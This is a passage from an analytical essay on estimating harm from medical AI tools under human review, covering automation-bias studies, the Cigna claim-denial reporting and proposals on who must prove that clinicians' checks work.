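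The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, restated the principle in January 2025. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) removes the opening condition about a human in the loop and adds that the assessment should reflect the manufacturer's intended setting and clinical workflow for the device. It also lists problems that can arise when people use the device, including overreliance, user error and foreseeable misuse.

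Both versions contain the phrase "rather than just", so neither rules out testing the model on its own. They are also only guiding principles, and manufacturers' binding duties come from device and AI law.

### Lay people with advice from ChatGPT

A trial of people deciding whether to see a doctor shows how far a tool's own score can differ from the result when people use it. Here the patient is the only reviewer. For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues recruited 600 people in Germany in March 2024, none of them medical professionals. Each participant read one of 27 symptom descriptions, written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. Each participant then saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, assigned at random, and answered again.

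The Ada app alone solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%. People who saw its advice improved from 53.2% correct to 64.5%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the app's score. People who saw ChatGPT's advice barely changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

Scores for models alone would not have predicted that. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of this kind of decision. Language models alone were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and lay people alone in 47.3% to 62.4%. Anyone who saw only those ranges would expect a chatbot's advice to help at least a little.

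Part of the explanation is that 83% of the ChatGPT group kept their first answer. Of the 50 people who changed theirs, 39 chose more urgent care. As a result, the group's accuracy on cases that needed no doctor fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Its accuracy on emergencies rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the percentages suggest that only about 22 people assessed an emergency.

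This pattern matters for judging harm because the overall accuracy score counts an unnecessary appointment and a missed emergency as equal errors, although the missed emergency is far more dangerous. ChatGPT's advice may therefore have made people somewhat safer without changing their accuracy, but the trial was too small to establish that.

Kopka and colleagues report how often these participants followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. Those rates would be useful because they resemble *m* and *i*, but the counts cannot be right. They list 170 people in the app group who started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice, but only about 141 people in that group started with a wrong answer.

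The trial was also simpler than real life, because participants judged somebody else's symptoms and saw a finished answer instead of talking to the chatbot. ChatGPT has also changed since 2024. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on their own on 45 cases. The best scored 74% and newer models were no better overall, but models released since then may do better. Clinicians know much more than these participants did, so only trials of clinicians working with AI can show whether they make better use of its advice.

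### The user can change the model's answer

When people type their own questions, they also affect what the model writes. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) studied this in *ChatBench* with 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgments. They tested GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b alone, then randomly assigned people to answer the questions by chatting with one of the models.

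Only 34% of the conversations resembled the test of the model alone, in which it receives the full question and its answer counts as final. The others differed, often because the user asked something else or left out information the model needed. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but that users got wrong even with its help. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, so most of these users' errors did not come from rejecting good advice.

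The same mechanism could affect patient messages, although these questions were not medical and both models are now old. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* describes 500 conversations between an AI decision aid and simulated patients. The aid's first choice of medical concept was correct 47.6% of the time for patients with limited health literacy and 81.9% for those with the highest.

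Patients, not doctors, write the questions in Epic's inbox. If patients at one clinic describe their symptoms less clearly than patients at another, the same model may have a higher *e* at the first clinic. *e* would then depend partly on the people who use the model, even though it is supposed to describe the model alone.

### Every site has a different system

A practical objection is that no single "whole system" exists to test. Two hospitals can buy the same product but give it to doctors with different training, workloads and patients. A trial at one may be a poor guide to the risk at the other, and few hospitals could afford to run their own trial for every new model.

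McDermid and colleagues describe the same difficulty with car parts. One safety standard lets engineers assess a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the authors advised on an electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, sit on the rear axle, or be arranged some other way. Analysing every possible arrangement proved more complex than analysing one actual design. A model that drafts text has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer is very unlikely to be able to analyse them all.

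That is an argument for dividing the testing. Weidinger and Isaac make model developers mainly responsible for testing capability, and the companies that build applications mainly responsible for testing how people use them. For patient messages, OpenAI would test GPT-4, and Epic would test its drafts with doctors in realistic inboxes. A hospital could then check whether its own conditions resemble those in Epic's test. If its doctors handle three times as many messages, it should not assume that Epic's result applies. Under the regulators' principles, manufacturers should likewise test devices in clinically relevant conditions, tell users about known limitations, and be able to monitor devices in real use.

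Simulated users might make some of this testing cheaper. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and compared its results with real people's on the same questions. At first the simulated users made too few mistakes, so their results greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training the simulator on real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy from about 0.4 to about 0.64. That might be good enough to choose which products to test with people, but it leaves a lot of room for error in a safety assessment.

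Reporting only *e* doesn't avoid the problem either, because *e* also varies with each hospital's prompts and patients.

### A good result can hide a bad model

A more serious objection is that hard-working reviewers can make a dangerous model look safe. Imagine two clinics whose doctors introduce no errors of their own. Clinic A uses a poor model, but its doctors check every draft closely. Clinic B uses a much better model, but its doctors check carelessly.

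| Per 1,000 drafts | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 200 | 20 |
| Harmful replies sent on a normal day | 10 (5% missed) | 10 (50% missed) |
| Harmful replies sent if doctors miss 60% | 120 | 12 |

On a normal day, both clinics have a harm rate of 1%. But if staff illness doubles everyone's workload and the doctors at both clinics start to miss 60% of harmful drafts, Clinic A sends ten times as many harmful replies as Clinic B. An assessor who visited on a normal day and reported only the system's harm rate would have called the clinics equally safe.

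Chang and colleagues measured an effect similar to the one in this invented example. GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used the models, and to 5 when people first tried each question themselves. Users sometimes corrected the weaker model's mistakes, and lost some of the stronger model's advantage by asking unclear questions. Chang and colleagues point out that a small gap might justify choosing a cheaper model. It also gives a safety assessor reason to ask how much of the result depends on the users' effort.

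Defenders of judging the whole system can reply that it includes the conditions in which reviewers work, so the assessor in this example judged only part of it. A proper test would cover busy days as well as quiet ones. This is a fair answer, but no test will cover every condition that weakens review, so the assessor also needs to know what happens when review fails completely.

McDermid and colleagues explain that traditional safety engineering requires systems to be designed so that no single failure creates a hazard, with several layers of control instead of one. If a doctor's attention is the only thing between a harmful draft and the patient, the system fails this requirement, however well the doctor has done so far. To see how bad a lapse in attention would be, the assessor has to look at *e*, which is 20% at Clinic A and 2% at Clinic B. Judging the whole system therefore requires testing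 the model too. Rismani and colleagues describe earlier research that similarly combines tests of the system, which reveal harms, with tests of its components, which help to find their causes.

The harm rate also doesn't reflect how much work the reviewing takes. For every 1,000 drafts, Clinic A's doctors have to find and correct 190 harmful ones, while Clinic B's correct 10. The extra work takes time from other patients, and a harm rate for messages doesn't count any harm to those patients.

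## The case for counting human review only where it is shown to work

The miss rates for the doctors at Clinic A and Clinic B were invented, and real clinics seldom know theirs. An assessor who wants to judge the whole system needs a value for *m* and has to assume one if nobody has measured it. Under the third view, the assessor assumes that reviewers catch nothing until somebody shows that people in that role, in those working conditions, do catch errors.

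GPT-4's drafts have an *e* of 7.1%. Without evidence about the doctors, the assessor reports 7.1%, as would an assessor who ignores reviewers altogether. If a hospital shows that its doctors miss half of the harmful drafts and spoil one in 200 of the sound ones, the assessor lowers the figure to 4.0%.

The evidence has to cover both how often reviewers miss errors and how often they spoil sound work. On a strict reading, the flawed drafts that physicians caught in Biro and colleagues' simulation don't count as evidence that review works, because nobody reported how often the physicians made sound drafts worse.

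Human review can continue even if the assessor gives it no credit in the risk estimate. A hospital, for example, can still have its doctors check every draft.

### Green's argument about government algorithms

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argued for a rule of this kind in government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concludes from the available research that people mostly can't.

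Green's other criticism follows from that one. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy a tool that critics call unreliable, and it answers them by promising that an official will make every final decision. The objection loses its force, and the agency buys the tool with its faults unfixed. If the official can't spot those faults, the oversight rule has made the tool more acceptable but no safer. Green calls this legitimizing the tool, and says it also helps vendors and agencies avoid answering for the harm.

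It is hard to prove that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad tools, because that requires knowing which tools they would have rejected without the rules. But Green's argument only partly depends on this claim. Even if an agency would have bought the tool anyway, pointing to an overseer who can't find errors doesn't answer complaints about them.

Green proposes presuming that an agency's planned oversight of an algorithm is ineffective "unless proven otherwise". The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce empirical evidence that the oversight works. This evidence would come from laboratory tests before adoption and from monitoring afterwards. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if its case won approval in a democratic public review.

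### 1.2 seconds per claim

The health insurer Cigna shows how little a required review can involve. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former staff to report on how Cigna's doctors did these reviews.

Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. An algorithm picked out claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Former staff said the doctors did not open the patients' files, and one said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

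One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours' work at 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about five years of full-time work, so whoever planned the workload cannot have expected a doctor to read the files.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and the test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, partly because no earlier record showed a deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence of how many denials were wrong.

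Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna's health plans later sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

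The case is limited evidence about AI. PXDX was more than a decade old and matched codes against a list, and the immediate harm to a patient was a bill. ProPublica also didn't establish what share of the denials were wrong. But if the former staff described the process accurately, a doctor who never saw the file had almost no way to notice a wrong denial, so an assessor could put *m* close to 1 without running an experiment. An assessor who knew only that the law required a doctor's review might have put *m* close to 0.

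### Why doctors may fail to catch errors

Cigna's doctors had no time to review anything. In four publications from 2025 and 2026, medical and legal scholars argue that review can fail even when doctors try to do it well, and they give different reasons.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same lump as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have a needless biopsy. A doctor who rejects it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy, and may be liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right. More broadly, the article argues that regulators expect busy clinicians to guarantee the safety of complicated software as well as look after patients, and that this moves responsibility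 from developers to doctors.

In this example the doctor has already noticed the likely error but may not act on it. A reviewer has to do both to catch an error. A doctor who notices 60% of a tool's errors and acts on 70% of those catches 42% of all the tool's errors, so *m* is 58%. Training doctors to spot mistakes would raise only the 60%.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) say in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* that a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. The first two help the reviewer notice an error, and the last two make it possible to act on it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build these conditions into buying, running and retiring AI systems, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

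An assessor can check the four conditions first. If one is clearly missing, as time was at Cigna, there is no reason to count the review and little reason to pay for a study of it. But a reviewer who has all four may still miss errors.

Some harms are invisible to any one reviewer. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can spread existing inequities on a huge scale, and that a supposedly neutral reviewer will overlook harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. They also say that constraints at work stop clinicians from questioning the software properly. They think that relying on constant human review is unrealistic, and may even add to the risk, in the many poorer countries where each clinician has a very large number of patients.

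Their article relies heavily on social theory and reports no miss rate, but it gives an assessor a reason to ask for results by patient group. If reviewers catch 80% of errors overall but only 40% of those affecting one minority, an assessor who uses the overall figure will overestimate how well review protects that minority. The article's remedies go well beyond measurement and include community bodies that can suspend harmful systems, and liability for the institutions that build and use them.

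The law professor Nicholson Price adds that there may be no suitable reviewer. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Price argues that providers are poorly prepared for the large share of AI governance that falls to them. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gives the example of a tool that does work that would otherwise require an ophthalmologist. If an ophthalmologist must check every answer, the tool is no use in a town without one.

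Price also asks hospitals to say what they want the human to do. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking that the result is right. Under the third view, a hospital could still value the explaining, but only the checking would lower the estimated error rate.

### Who has to prove what

Under the third view, anyone who claims that human review makes a model safer must show that it does. Policies usually require human review and leave critics to show that it fails. In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) frames the underlying question as whether a safeguard works in the conditions where it has to protect the patient, rather than whether it exists.

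Green puts the burden on the government agency, before it adopts the tool. A hospital's position is a little different because it usually buys a product that somebody else designed and tested. For a tool like Epic's, the burden could be divided like this:

| Decision | Who must produce evidence | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the tool with review listed as a safeguard | The developer | Reviewers of the intended kind correct more drafts than they spoil |
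| Starting to use it at a hospital | The hospital | Its reviewers have similar training, time and workload to those in the test |
| Continuing to claim credit for review | The hospital | Its reviewers still catch errors |
| Sending replies without prior approval | Whoever proposes the change | The model is safe enough without a reviewer |

The third row is there because credit for human review can go out of date. For instance, the US health agency AHRQ warns that a reliable model may make reviewers less vigilant. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes an "autonomy safety case", a document that ties what the software is allowed to do to evidence from the place where it is used. If the conditions behind that evidence stop holding, the hospital should withdraw or reduce the software's authority.

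Liu and Liu also distinguish software that prepares an action for a person to authorise from software that acts without approval in each case. The last row is a change from the first kind to the second. Evidence that doctors are excellent reviewers can't justify this change, because they will no longer be reviewing each reply in time.

The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the oversight was effective. A lack of reported accidents is also weak evidence that review works, because errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, as Price (2026) explains in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*. Tests that plant errors for reviewers to catch provide better evidence.

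The American Medical Association (AMA) has asked for proof that AI systems work, but not that physicians' checks on them do. Its October 2026 framework for AI that carries out tasks says that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. Two months earlier, its chief executive, John Whyte, had said that "physicians have to be in the loop", as Axios reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A supporter of the third view would agree with the framework and ask the AMA for the same kind of evidence about the physicians' checks.

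### The cost of waiting for proof

The assumption that reviewers catch no errors is probably wrong, because most doctors catch some. If a hospital rejects a tool because the assessor gave its doctors no credit, patients continue to receive the existing care, which also harms people.

In a hypothetical clinic that answers 1,000 messages a week, doctors writing unaided send 60 harmful replies. A model would produce 71 harmful drafts, so an assessor who gives no credit for review would advise against using it. But if the doctors caught half of those drafts and made five sound ones harmful, patients would receive about 40 harmful replies a week, 20 fewer than without the model. Delaying the model's use for eight weeks to test the reviewers would therefore lead to about 160 avoidable harmful replies.

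If the same doctors caught only a tenth of the harmful drafts, however, the tool would lead to about 69 harmful replies a week, nine more than before. Without evidence, the clinic doesn't know which situation it is in.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) explains that Price wants clinicians to have clear and limited duties for now. In the long run, Price wants regulators to test AI with minimal clinician oversight and have experts spot-check it once it is on the market. A tool that passed could be used in places with no specialists. This would help only if the model were good enough alone, and the one in the example is not.

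Other supporters of strict evidence would accept less of it for some tools. In 2024 a team that wanted regulators to judge medical AI by patients' outcomes conceded that this could be a "significant lift" for companies and might not be necessary for every use, according to UC San Diego. Liu and Liu also call for governance in proportion to the risk. An AI that drafts appointment reminders would then need much less proof than one that answers questions about chest pain.

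Holders of the third view could also reply that a risk estimate doesn't by itself decide whether to adopt a tool. A hospital can give review no credit and still adopt a tool if *e* is lower than the rate of harm without the tool. That may often be true where patients would otherwise get no advice. Where it isn't, the hospital could try the tool in one clinic, with extra checks, and collect the missing evidence there.

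They could also defend the assumption of zero by its effect on developers. A developer whose product gets full credit for an untested reviewer has no reason to run a test, since the result could only make the product look worse. Starting from zero gives the developer a reason to test, because every error that reviewers are shown to catch improves the product's score. This seems to me the best argument for the rule, and it holds even if zero is a poor guess about the average doctor.

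The argument is weaker for a small hospital that can't afford the test. Price suggests that academic centres, policymakers and non-governmental organisations develop shared standards for such hospitals.

Giving reviewers zero credit can also be too generous. Emanuel, the technology investor Khosla and colleagues argue in an August 2026 JAMA essay that where AI consistently outperforms humans, people who try to correct it are likely to make it perform worse. If they are right about a particular tool, its reviewers should get negative credit, so an assessor with no evidence about the reviewers should report *e* only as a provisional figure.

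## Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

The three views give different figures only if reviewers change the outcome, so the differences depend largely on the miss rate, *m*. In Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox, physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. In experiments with other kinds of advice, *m* is mostly between 40% and 80%. A few of these experiments also measured how often people make the same mistakes without a machine's advice.

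### Following a machine and waiting for one

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, says autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because imperfect automated guidance made people complacent and worse at making decisions. It cites Skitka and colleagues, who argued that people given automated cues are less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they already have.

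*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues. It covers both following wrong advice and reviewer omissions, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out.

When a model leaves something out, its reviewer can easily leave it out too, as when a draft omits the advice to go to hospital and the doctor doesn't add it. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so experiments that only plant wrong statements test the less common problem.

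A 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt documented automation bias in clinical decision support. Five years later, in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues could still point to only a few studies in health care. In one, by Goddard and colleagues, general practitioners chose drugs for invented patients, then saw the software's advice and could change their minds. Wrong advice led some to abandon a correct answer.

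### Students with a faulty prescribing system

Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error and compared them with the errors people make unaided. They asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

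Each student worked through three cases with no alerts, three in which the software flagged the dangerous drug, and three in which it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student left out the safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students could have checked every alert, because they had access to a standard drug reference throughout. The instructions said that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check them.

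Students missed 78% of dangerous drugs when the software gave no alert, but they also missed 49% without the software. Automation bias accounts for the 29-percentage-point difference. With false alarms, nearly all of the error came from the software, since students seldom dropped a safe drug without an alert.

An assessor estimating how many errors reach patients needs the full 78% miss rate. The 29 points measure how much worse reviewers perform because of a machine that gives no warning. Many experiments measure only one of these, and people often quote a high miss rate as though automation bias explained all of it.

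Interruptions and more complicated cases made no clear difference to either kind of error. This is surprising if workload is what weakens review, but each interrupted case had only one interruption, which is much less demanding than an inbox of sixty messages.

### Radiologists and mammograms

Students might know too little to challenge a computer's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, some with long careers. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written the suggestions.

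The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the suspicion of cancer, which could lead to needless tests for healthy women.

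Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The radiologists got about a fifth wrong even when shown the right answer, so they would surely have misjudged some of the 12 unaided. The fall from 80% to 20% also reflects both the help from right suggestions and the misleading effect of wrong ones. The miss rates implied here, from 55% to 80%, are for wrong ratings, not all of which are harmful, and the share that would have hurt a patient is unknown.

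Two smaller studies did include unaided readings. In one, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is a fairly pure case of reviewer omission, because the readers missed these cancers without a false prompt at the site to mislead them.

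The other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, looked at false alarms, where the AI marks an aneurysm that isn't there. Nine readers examined 20 scans of the arteries in the brain, once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans with false alarms unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

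Experience seems to protect reviewers somewhat. It is hard to say how much, because the very experienced group in the mammogram study had only five people and each group in the aneurysm study contributed only 30 readings of false alarms. A hospital whose reviewers are senior radiologists can reasonably hope for a lower *m* than one that uses trainees, but it has no reason from these studies to expect an *m* near zero.

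### Physicians with training in AI

A hospital might also try training its reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

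Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult conventional sources or suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and planted serious errors in the suggestions offered to them for three of the six patients. Three other physicians, blinded to group, scored the answers for the choice of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

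The physicians given sound suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages probably cover all six patients. If so, they understate the effect of the flawed advice, which was given for only three of them. If the group with flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three patients whose suggestions were sound, the whole difference comes from the other three, where the physicians' top diagnosis would have been right only about 62% of the time. That would put *m* at about 38%. Looking at the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so *m* may have been higher among physicians who read the bad advice.

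The trial shows that a hospital can't treat a 20-hour course as evidence that its reviewers catch errors. It doesn't prove that training is ineffective because, as Sánchez points out, every physician in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have done much worse.

### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that Qazi and colleagues' result may show how any wrong information affects reasoning, rather than automation bias. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may also mislead a doctor.

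The trial can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both of its groups had advice from ChatGPT. Separating them would require a control group that receives the same wrong suggestions, word for word, from a human colleague. Trust in automation would explain part of the effect if that group did better, but none of it if the group did just as badly.

A group with no suggestions would also be useful, because the physicians in the trial who scored 84.9% had help from a capable model. If physicians working alone would have scored 75%, the flawed suggestions lowered the others' score by less than two points, and most of the gap comes from the help they didn't get.

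An earlier experiment comes close to the comparison called for in the reply. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and written diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two of the eight X-rays.

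Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but the advice was a short note on a screen in both cases. Doctors might find a fluent chatbot more persuasive than a note, and they might more easily doubt a colleague they can question.

Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. Asking doctors whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to learn whether they check its advice.

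Among the radiologists, 28% answered both of the cases with wrong advice incorrectly, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. That gives an *m* of about 50% for the radiologists and 62% for the others. Two cases per doctor are too few to support Gaube and colleagues' conclusion that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice. If every radiologist had an even chance of missing each error, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% both right by luck alone, which is close to the actual results. The other physicians' results are also close to what luck would produce at their average rate. That may be one reason why none of the participant characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled. To find out whether some of its doctors are much weaker reviewers than others,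 a clinic would have to test each of them on many more errors.

An assessor measuring the harm rate doesn't need to know why a doctor missed wrong advice, because the patient receives the same bad advice whether the doctor was deferring to a machine or would have believed anyone. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, because a course on the weaknesses of chatbots can't do much about a general tendency to build on the first diagnosis one reads. It also matters for a fair comparison with existing care, in which doctors already receive some wrong advice from each other.

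### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the machine makes mistakes. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study were warned and still made errors in most of the cases with wrong alerts. The warning may have helped a little, but every student received it, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments that compared warned and unwarned people. The participants, none of whom took part as clinicians, pretended to be doctors and sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures and got ten wrong, all of the same kind. The participants then sorted another 25 without the AI.

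In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. On the pictures that the AI mislabelled, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The difference between the first two groups could be chance, and the difference between the first and third was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures.

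The second experiment tested a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with about 30% for those who didn't.

The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new people, and this time the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on. Warned participants got 32% of the mislabelled pictures wrong and unwarned ones 35%. A group who sorted the same pictures without the AI got 4% wrong, so nearly all of the other groups' errors came from the AI. The warning did seem to help after the researchers switched the AI off. The warned group's error rate on that kind of picture fell to 15%, which was not significantly different from the 6% rate among people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group's rate was still 24%.

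The same warning worked once and nearly failed once, which suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on it. The task should also have given the warning its best chance of working, because anyone who looked carefully could see the AI's mistakes. A doctor who takes the warning seriously and looks hard may still miss a subtle clinical error.

Knowing the error rate doesn't seem to be enough either. The uninformed students in the first experiment followed the AI even though they had noticed roughly how often it was wrong. They guessed afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%.

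A warning can only work by making people check more, or more critically. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring decisions, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. But Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people looked at all the information they needed to expose a wrong recommendation and still accepted it, which is called "looking but not seeing". Logs of what a reviewer opened can therefore show that a check was skipped, as with Cigna's denials, but not that a check worked.

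### Explanations

According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested other safeguards, including showing users how confident the system is in its answer and teaching them how it reasons. Language models can also produce reasons for each answer, so a doctor could in principle find the flaw in them and reject the conclusion.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The wrong answers were GPT-4's own mistakes, which the researchers left in.

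| Format | Cases GPT-4 got wrong (of 20) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 5 | 31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five | 7 | 80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step argument | 4 | 30% | +12.2 points |

The list of five diagnoses did badly, even though medical schools teach doctors to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

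Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the plain answer. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% of the time with the plain answer, which gave hardly any explanation. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the plain answer, apparently because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned this way and radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses a little more readily. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage.

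These percentages also aren't quite miss rates. A radiologist counted as following GPT-4 if their diagnoses matched, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. A radiologist who rejected GPT-4's wrong diagnosis counted as overriding it, but might have replaced it with a different wrong one. The share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses that ended in a wrong final diagnosis was therefore at least 30%, and probably more.

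Other results on explanations are no more encouraging. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that a simple explanation listing the factors behind the AI's suggested prescription did not make doctors significantly more likely to follow it. Several doctors said the factors made little physiological sense. The paper also describes an earlier study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect users from recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made poor.

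The format still matters to an assessor because, going by the list's 80% and the plain answer's 31%, a software update that changes only how the answer is displayed could more than double the number of wrong diagnoses doctors accept. A miss rate measured before such an update would no longer apply.

### From the experiment to the clinic

None of these figures can go straight into an estimate for a hospital, and the reasons push *m* in different directions.

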